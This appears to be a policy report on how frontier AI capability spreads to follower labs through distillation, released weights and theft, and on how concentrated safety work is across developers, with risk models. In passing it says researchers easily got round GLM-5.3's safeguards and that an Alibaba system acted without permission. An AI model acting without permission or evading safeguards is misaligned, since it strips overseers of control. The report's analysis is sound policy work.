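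*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, and the figure for one Alibaba campaign had reached 151 million exchanges. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of press coverage, lists among the alleged methods paying with stolen credit cards, buying transcripts from resellers, and quietly passing the operators' own customers' requests to Claude to keep its answers.

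The accused companies said little in response. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims by late February. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a defence from Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Computer Weekly adds that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' work without permission. The companies' complaint could still be true, even if this may make it hypocritical.

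American security agencies gave the allegations some support on 8 September with an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. Anthropic can see who queried Claude and how often, but not what a rival did with the replies. Neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the advisory measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

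Epoch AI has tried to estimate the effect of distillation from other evidence. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Narrow skills therefore seem to transfer much more easily than broad ability. The training used about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, so the alleged campaigns were easily large enough to matter.

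Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A fourfold reduction, for example, would leave a 2.5-fold gap. The lag would then fall from 25 months to 10 if costs drop threefold a year, or from 15 months to 6 if they drop sixfold. The six-month figure is close to the lag that evaluators observe, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match may be luck.

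Distillation can explain only part of how followers catch up, because models that reason well usually also need reinforcement learning, in which they improve by trial and error on tasks. A follower must itself build these tasks and pay for the training.

### Released weights and theft

A developer can skip the long first stage of training by starting from someone else's published model. Z.ai skipped that stage for GLM-5.3 by starting from its own earlier work. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training of GLM-5.2's base model, and those improvements more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 had been public since June under a permissive licence, so another company could have tried the same thing.

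A company that builds on released weights still needs suitable training tasks, which are scarce. Z.ai's developers couldn't build enough of them by hand and had AI agents make more, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Still, released weights let companies that could never afford a frontier training run get near the frontier, at least in one skill. More companies can therefore produce a dangerous model than can train a frontier model from scratch.

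Theft would be faster than any of this. Pilz and his colleagues warn that competitors, states or large terrorist groups might break into a leading company and copy its model weights. The thief would immediately have the leader's best model, without the leader's monitoring. The thief would probably keep the model secret, so it wouldn't show up in estimates of the lag, which depend on released models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 allegations concern something less drastic, the use of outputs from models already on sale.

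### Rising costs and scarce chips

Old capabilities get cheaper, but the leaders keep spending more to develop new ones. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars.

Followers fall further behind only if their budgets don't keep up with the leader's. If costs fall sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by 15 months. If the leader then triples its spending and the follower can't, the lag for the new capability is 23 months. If both triple their spending, the lag stays at 15 months. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hasn't either.

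Followers may find it harder to raise money. Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, and a Bloomberg analyst called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable", according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

Chinese followers also have trouble buying chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet make enough equivalents. Epoch AI expects these limits to keep the gap between American and Chinese AI from narrowing much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, since companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad and China may learn to produce its own. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening.

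DeepSeek's success in 2025 led some people to conclude that export controls on advanced chips had failed. Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories got so far partly by distilling American models, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Both could be partly right if the controls slow Chinese developers and distillation helps them make up some of the lost time. But the controls mainly limit training. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, people in other countries can run it on chips that Chinese companies can't buy.

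The leaders may also gain from using their own AI systems. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the developer that can run the most copies of the best system will improve fastest, and followers could fall further behind even if the compute gap stays constant. Epoch AI considered this effect small in April 2026 but expected it to matter within a few years.

### Defences against distillation

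Leaders can ban accounts that behave like data collectors, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Its figures still grew from 16 million exchanges to 151 million, which suggests that such measures have not ended the practice, although Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. Resellers and stolen accounts are hard to tell apart from the real customers each leader has to keep selling to.

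Withholding the best model is a stronger defence, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, its strongest model for hacking, only to vetted organisations, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. This costs the leader sales and keeps the model from many people who would use it for cyber-defence. It also doesn't stop followers from developing similar capabilities in other ways. GLM-5.3 nearly matched the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although Anthropic never sold that model openly.

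### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Followers can also slow diffusion by keeping their weights private. Several have changed their policies, some toward closed weights and others toward open ones. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success with open ones. A developer that chooses either policy for commercial reasons can reverse it when the market changes.

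Z.ai's planned two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was different because the company cited safety. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. In Z.ai's own tests, the model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

Z.ai planned to give selected partners access first and to keep the most sensitive functions for verified users until the weights came out. Its safeguards included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. But the company published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion, while the main model's weights were still due.

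According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the full release came on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, but Z.ai's own post came on 28 August. The delay therefore lasted 11 to 14 days, less than a tenth of a half-year lag. Hugging Face has since listed about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month and 37 compressed versions that need less memory.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models, and they can keep that rule as long as they like. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could restrict GLM-5.3 only until it published the weights. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious fault or warn the maintainers of some vulnerable software, but it was not enough to produce safeguards that held against Anthropic's researchers. Kumari writes that the researchers got round them with fairly simple techniques.

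### The dispute over restricting open weights

Governments could try to slow the spread of AI capability by restricting open-weight models. The United States seemed close to doing so in July 2026, just after Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories over distillation.

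*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter published by a coalition of companies on 24 July, opposes broad restrictions on open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories object to a few closed providers controlling the most advanced AI. A security breach or fault at one provider could affect everyone who relies on it, outsiders might not be able to see the fault, and customers could become locked in. With open weights, an organisation can run a model on its own machines, keep its data there and adapt the model, and independent researchers can look for weaknesses.

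The signatories admit that open weights carry risks, but think openness may still be one of the best routes to safety, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They want narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction through distillation, but no general limits on the technique. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules against open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

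Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to sign and replied on 27 July in a post the company published. He denied ever having wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition, but that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, which he said it could do in secret, without releasing any weights. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

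Amodei rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. His counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter relies mainly on the history of open-source software, where people can find a flaw and distribute a repair within days. That comparison is reasonable for hacking, but we can learn very little from it about pandemics.

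Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the dispute, since OpenAI and Google sell closed models and signed the letter anyway. OpenAI's position is unclear, because its president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3.

Both sides oppose a general ban and accept some action against unlawful distillation, so in practice they disagree about what to do when a particular model looks dangerous. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but don't say what evidence would justify one. Amodei wants the decision to depend on test results, but doesn't say in the post who would have the power to block a release. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in August that the choice between regulation that concentrates power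 and wide distribution through open models is a false one.

The two aims can still conflict. If a company has to pass a test before it may publish a model, the leaders can bear the cost more easily than a small rival. Industry proposals that Amodei welcomes would reduce that problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The rules would still cover Moonshot and Z.ai, but an American law can't stop those companies from releasing models. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because those weapons would endanger China too.

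## Who does the safety work, and how concentrated is it?

No AI developer seems to publish an audited safety budget. The newest company accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic's three main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety work is not among them, and most of it presumably counts as research and development, along with the training of more capable models. Anthropic also runs its computing power as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers.

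Outsiders have to use papers, staff numbers and grants to infer who does the safety work. Most of this evidence points to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Safety papers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a count of safety papers from nine leading companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counted research that could plausibly help prevent extreme harm from misuse or loss of control. This included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. It left out research on making models more capable, papers on factual errors by models, and the documents companies publish to describe a new model.

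| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | All papers | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 2.01 (C) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 2.28 (C) |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 (F) |
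| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90%.

That share has no steady trend. It was 100% in 2023, 85% in 2024, 93% in 2025 and 83% in the first five months of 2026. The yearly totals are so small that a few papers noticeably change the share. If Meta had published one paper in 2026 instead of three, the figure for that year would be 91%.

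The list began as a dataset that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch, his project on how companies try to avert catastrophic risks. His entries run to July 2025. The institute's staff then added later papers and entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. They may have missed work in Chinese, and they couldn't count research that companies kept private.

However, the list would have to be badly incomplete to change the result. Even if it omits 20 papers by the other six companies, the three leaders still published 78% of the total. Their share would fall to half only if the list omitted 101 papers by the other six.

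A bigger problem is that the number of papers doesn't measure spending. Two people might write one paper in a month, while another might take a large team a year and cost millions of dollars in computing. Companies also have different reasons to publish. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, so safety papers probably help its reputation and hiring. A company that competes on price has less to gain from them. Some useful contributions aren't papers. DeepSeek, for instance, releases saved copies of its models from partway through training, which outside researchers can study.

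The 90% is also a share of what these nine companies published. The institute didn't count papers from universities, nonprofits, government bodies or Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of research that is about safety at the three leading companies, using 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers. A language model classified each piece as safety or non-safety based on its title. By this estimate, the safety share has fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. A company's safety share can fall even if it publishes more safety papers every year.

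The fall in safety's share of Anthropic's publications may not reflect a decline in its safety work. The company posts much of its alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) on a separate site that the analysis didn't cover. It has also begun to write more about products such as Claude Code, which lowers the share even if safety work hasn't shrunk. The size of each company's share is unreliable too, because leading companies rarely publish the methods that make their best models more capable. Safety is therefore probably a larger share of their published work than of all their work.

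### How the index scores companies

The paper count is one of 37 indicators behind the overall scores. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and the other four did not.

Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety (preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities). Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, which appears as a C in the institute's scorecard and a C+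 in its text.

The largest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth. This does not independently confirm the paper count, because the experts could see the count when they graded.

The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies claim. Two of its indicators are also odd measures of safety: whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that ignored the questionnaire could lose marks for that and leave the experts with less evidence on the other indicators.

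The grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, as has OpenAI's, while Meta's has risen. This is slight evidence that most followers are dropping further behind the leaders in safety practice. It is only slight because the institute added two indicators and one expert between editions, and because its evidence dates from before Z.ai decided in August to delay GLM-5.3.

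### Safety work at the followers

Z.ai has no papers on the list, but in its answers to the questionnaire it described a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff, who prevent jailbreaks and build classifiers and other controls for its products. It said it logs its employees' use of its models and analyses the logs for abnormal activity. It also reported that it had a written emergency plan with staff on call at all hours, and that within the past year it had held a live drill and tested returning every user to an earlier version of a model.

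Z.ai said that no independent organisation had tested its latest model for dangerous capabilities before release. Experts gave the company an F for risk assessment. Its emergency plan doesn't cover copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Reviewers praised the company for being more open than its peers about signs of misalignment in its models, and thought it responded properly after one of its systems acted without permission. On safety benchmarks and documented harms, Alibaba and Z.ai both got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

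The paper count therefore makes these two companies look further behind the leaders in everyday product safety than they are. It is a better guide to research on extreme risks, where reviewers found little sign of activity at either company. The Future of Life Institute attributes both companies' overall grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative.

There is less evidence on Mistral and xAI because neither answered the questionnaire. Mistral, the leading European developer, has published no safety framework, and reviewers complained that its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI. xAI has published a framework, but reviewers noted that it gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses one of its thresholds.

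### Safety staff

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, described the result as a disturbing imbalance.

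Glass.ai estimated that 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, were safety staff, a figure that also appears in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai placed 119 of the 373 at Anthropic.

The estimate of 373 could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted temporary fellows, people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults) and staff who work on protecting users' mental health, so the figure is too high as a measure of work on extreme risks. But Glass.ai will have missed people who don't describe their jobs online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a better figure. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. If so, no count of safety jobs would capture the effort, and outsiders have no way to check.

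The Future of Life Institute asked companies how large their technical safety teams were. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" at its Safety Center, while OpenAI and Anthropic listed the subjects their teams work on. A ratio between Glass.ai's figure of 119 and Z.ai's "10+" would be unreliable, because Z.ai's figure has no upper limit and Glass.ai used a much broader definition of safety work.

Staff numbers also leave out computing power, which may well cost more than salaries. If the 119 staff counted at Anthropic each earned $350,000, roughly a junior researcher's pay there, their salaries would total about $42 million a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If 1% of that went to safety, it would come to about $59 million in six months. Outsiders don't know whether the real share is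 1% or 20%.

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research when it set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year, it had dissolved the team and both of the team's leaders had left.

### Grants and outside testing

The leaders also pay for safety research at other organisations. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that AISI created. The Future of Life Institute, citing an outside directory of grants, reports that Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year through its own fund. Anthropic funds and mentors researchers for four months at a time, but the institute gives no total for the programme. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer outside researchers free use of their models, typically worth up to $1,000 each.

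The institute identified no dedicated grant programme for safety research at any of the other six companies. Safety effort is even more concentrated by this measure than by paper count, though the grants are small compared with what the leaders spend on computing. Among the followers, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral do contribute by publishing their weights, which lets any researcher examine their models closely. Closed companies rarely offer this access.

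A much larger sum may come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. In its account of the promise, OpenAI doesn't say how the foundation will divide the money. If a tenth went to AI resilience, that would be $100 million, more than six times the most that Google DeepMind reportedly gives in a year. Some of it would probably pay for society's defences rather than for safer models.

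Government institutes and nonprofits could in principle do the safety work that followers don't do. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to two of the government institutes, AISI and CAISI. Other testers rely partly on the companies. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its outside evaluators, though it says the payments don't depend on what they find.

Before a release, outside testers work mainly with the leading companies. OpenAI named seven organisations that had tested GPT-5.5 in advance. An eighth, the nonprofit METR, had early access but chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. Meta listed eight organisations that worked on its latest model, while Z.ai listed none. AISI and CAISI did test Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but they published their results after the model was available for anyone to download.

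China has its own safety institutions. Yi Zeng, one of the seven experts who graded the companies, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI. A count of company papers leaves out research at such institutions, so it may understate China's total effort. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have also signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, and Chinese law imposes some requirements on them. On loss of control, however, the Future of Life Institute lists government guidance and speeches but no binding rules.

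### Do followers spend a smaller share, or just less?

Smaller followers almost certainly spend less on safety in absolute terms. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about $105 million. Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of that year and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If Z.ai had spent a tenth of its 2025 revenue on safety, that would have been $10.5 million, about as much as Google DeepMind reportedly gives to outside researchers each year.

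It is much harder to tell whether Z.ai devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety. Anthropic published 20 safety papers in 2025, when by Epoch AI's estimate it had more than ten times Z.ai's computing budget. At the same rate of papers per dollar of computing, Z.ai would have published fewer than two. If a company averages one paper a year and its papers appear at random, it will publish none in about 37% of years (e⁻¹). So a year without papers doesn't show that Z.ai cares less about safety than Anthropic does. Three or four such years are somewhat stronger evidence, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's computing budget was ten times Z.ai's in all of them.

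The Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from xAI and no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued it at about $250 billion. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, published nine safety papers in nearly three and a half years. Both companies probably devote a smaller share of their resources to research on extreme risks than Anthropic does.

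How to raise low safety spending depends on why it is low. A small company that gives safety a fair share of its budget will spend more as it grows, but a rich company that gives it little may never spend more without outside pressure. Even if a small company spends the same share as a large one, it can still have too little money for safety, because some safety work costs about the same at any size. For example, a developer that earns $105 million a year needs much the same experts and experiments as one that earns $30 billion to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

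### Weakened pledges

The companies that publish the most safety research have also loosened their safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and it now promises to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead. Meta's previous framework called for stopping work on a model at the most dangerous capability level, but its new one, from April 2026, calls for developing the model with mitigations.

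Google DeepMind and OpenAI had begun to weaken their safety commitments earlier. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" pause development if its safeguards weren't ready, then that it might. The latest versions of its policy make no such commitment. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strong precautions by one company alone could be counterproductive. By that reasoning, a careless follower adds its own risk and gives the leaders a reason to be less careful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised such conditions at every company that has them, and the institute warns of "a collective race to the bottom".

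Some of what a company gives up for safety does not appear in its safety budget. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can cost far more in lost sales than a research team does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

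A large safety staff doesn't guarantee influence over decisions either. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's view that the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws, to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz finds a stronger safety culture at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but thinks even there, many people underestimate the problem. The index's experts weren't impressed by either company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and gave both companies a D+ for existential safety.

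## How does total risk depend on where safety effort is spent?

Uneven safety spending is a problem only if safety work at one developer can't replace work at another. A simple model shows when this is the case.

### A model of total risk

Suppose that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given year with probability p_i. A catastrophe counts against the developer whose model was involved, whether the model acted on its own or a stranger misused a downloaded copy. If the developers' failures are independent of each other, total risk is

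R = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. With two developers whose risks are 10% and 20%, R is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. When every p_i is small, R is only slightly less than their sum.

Safety effort lowers p_i. For illustration, let one unit of effort halve a developer's risk. If q_i is a follower's risk before any further effort, and it then adds e_i units of its own while each leader adds E units, the follower's risk becomes

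p_i = q_i × 2^(−(e_i + bE)).

The spillover, b, is the share of the leaders' effort that also protects followers' models. If b is 0, the leaders' work protects only their own models, while if b is 1, each unit of their effort protects a follower's model as much as a unit of the follower's own effort would. Spillover includes safety methods that followers copy and defences such as repaired software. A leader's own risk is q_i × 2^(−E).

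Residual risk is the value of R when the leaders' p is zero:

R_residual = 1 − ∏(1 − p_j), for followers j only.

Without spillover, no leader's budget can push R below this level.

### Two invented cases

Both of these cases have three leaders, ten followers and no spillover. All the starting risks are invented.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at each leader | 0.2% | 3% |
| Risk at each follower | 1% | 0.05% |
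| Total risk | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Total risk if the leaders cut theirs tenfold | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Total risk if the followers halve theirs instead | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Residual risk | 9.6% | 0.5% |

Both changes take about ten units of effort, since a tenfold cut takes 3.3 units at each of three leaders and halving takes one unit at each of ten followers. That effort lowers total risk far more when spent at the followers in Case A and at the leaders in Case B. The yearly risks are set high to make the differences easy to see, but dividing every starting risk by 100 would hardly change the proportions.

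The combined risk from followers depends on how risky each one is as well as how many there are. A hundred followers at 0.1% each have a combined risk of 9.5%, almost the same as ten at 1%. Ten followers pose more risk than three leaders only if each follower carries more than about three-tenths of a leader's risk. Whether they do depends on how dangerous a capability still is by the time followers have it.

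Spillover can reverse the result for Case A. If the leaders again cut their own risk tenfold, total risk depends on b as follows:

| Spillover b | Total risk in Case A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% |
| 0.25 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1.1% |

When the spillover is a quarter, effort at the leaders lowers total risk as much as the same effort at the followers, because all ten followers benefit from it. So the leaders can be the best place to spend money even when nearly all the risk is elsewhere.

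Spillover also affects how fast total risk grows when the leaders' safety budgets keep pace with progress. Suppose that progress doubles every developer's underlying risk each year. A leader must then add one unit of effort a year to keep its own risk constant. Each follower gets b units from this and must add the remaining 1 − b itself. If b is 0.5 and the followers add nothing, their risk grows by 41% a year. Total risk in Case A then rises from 10.1% to 13.8% after one year, compared with 18.8% without spillover, while the leaders' own risk stays at 0.2%.

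### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The model treats each developer's risk separately, but one developer's effort often changes how much another's is worth. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways separate efforts can combine into a good that everyone shares. Under the usual rule, the amount of the good is the sum of the efforts. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest effort, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest.

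The economist Varian illustrates the rules with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' total work. If attackers can climb over the lowest part, the city's safety depends on the height of that part. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, work on the others adds nothing.

Misuse of open-weight models is close to the weakest-link case, because attackers can choose the least protected model. Suppose nine of the ten followers in Case A make their models perfectly safe. Total risk falls to 1.6% under the formula, but it stays near 10% if the attackers who would have used those nine models switch to the tenth. The true figure is probably in between, because some attackers won't bother to switch and the tenth model may not suit all of them.

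Discovering a reusable alignment method is close to the best-shot case, since only one laboratory has to find it. Concentrating that research at a few well-equipped companies may even be efficient. But every developer of a dangerous model then has to adopt the method, so one that works but is expensive to apply could still leave b low.

When teams find and repair flaws in widely used software, the total benefit is closer to the sum of their efforts. Two teams that each repair 500 different flaws leave attackers with 1,000 fewer to exploit. It doesn't matter which team repairs which flaw, although two teams that find the same one have wasted some effort.

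Hirshleifer's main result seems at first to contradict the worry about followers. People provide too little of a shared good under all three rules, but the shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who neglects their part suffers the consequences too, and nobody else can make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, one good effort is enough, so everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

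The result is less comforting when developers differ in how much they stand to lose. Varian assumes that a developer gains v if the system works, pays c per unit of effort x, and stops when another unit would cost more than it is worth. Suppose, for example, that the chance of failure is e^(−x). The developer then stops when v × e^(−x) = c, which leaves a failure probability of c/v. If c is 10 for everyone, and v is 1,000 for a leader and 50 for a follower, the leader would accept a 1% chance of failure and the follower 20%.

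The chance of failure is 20% under the weakest-link rule, because the leader gains nothing by doing more than the follower will match. It is 1% under either of the other rules, because the leader does all the work and the follower benefits without contributing. If developers have different costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since one of the newcomers may find safety especially expensive. If all the developers are identical, Varian finds that they voluntarily put in the right amount of effort, however many there are.

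AI developers differ widely, and much of the harm would fall on people outside them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure in which companies have too little incentive to invest in reducing harms to third parties. For a follower, v may be only a small part of the public's loss.

The rules also affect which remedy works. In a weakest-link system, Varian finds that making developers pay for whatever damage occurs does not generally produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule can produce it, because developers pay only if they fall below a set standard of care. That suggests a minimum standard for every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model, though courts would have to be able to enforce it.

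### How competition affects the leaders' own safety

So far we have assumed that the leaders' risk depends only on their own effort. But the leaders may take fewer precautions if followers are close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

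Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none gains by changing its choice, when the gain equals the cost:

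s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en).

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e). It falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when each knows everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

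| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the second-best by Δ, its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a smaller lead makes the winner less safe. If the model is right, diffusion can both raise the leaders' own risk and spread risk to others.

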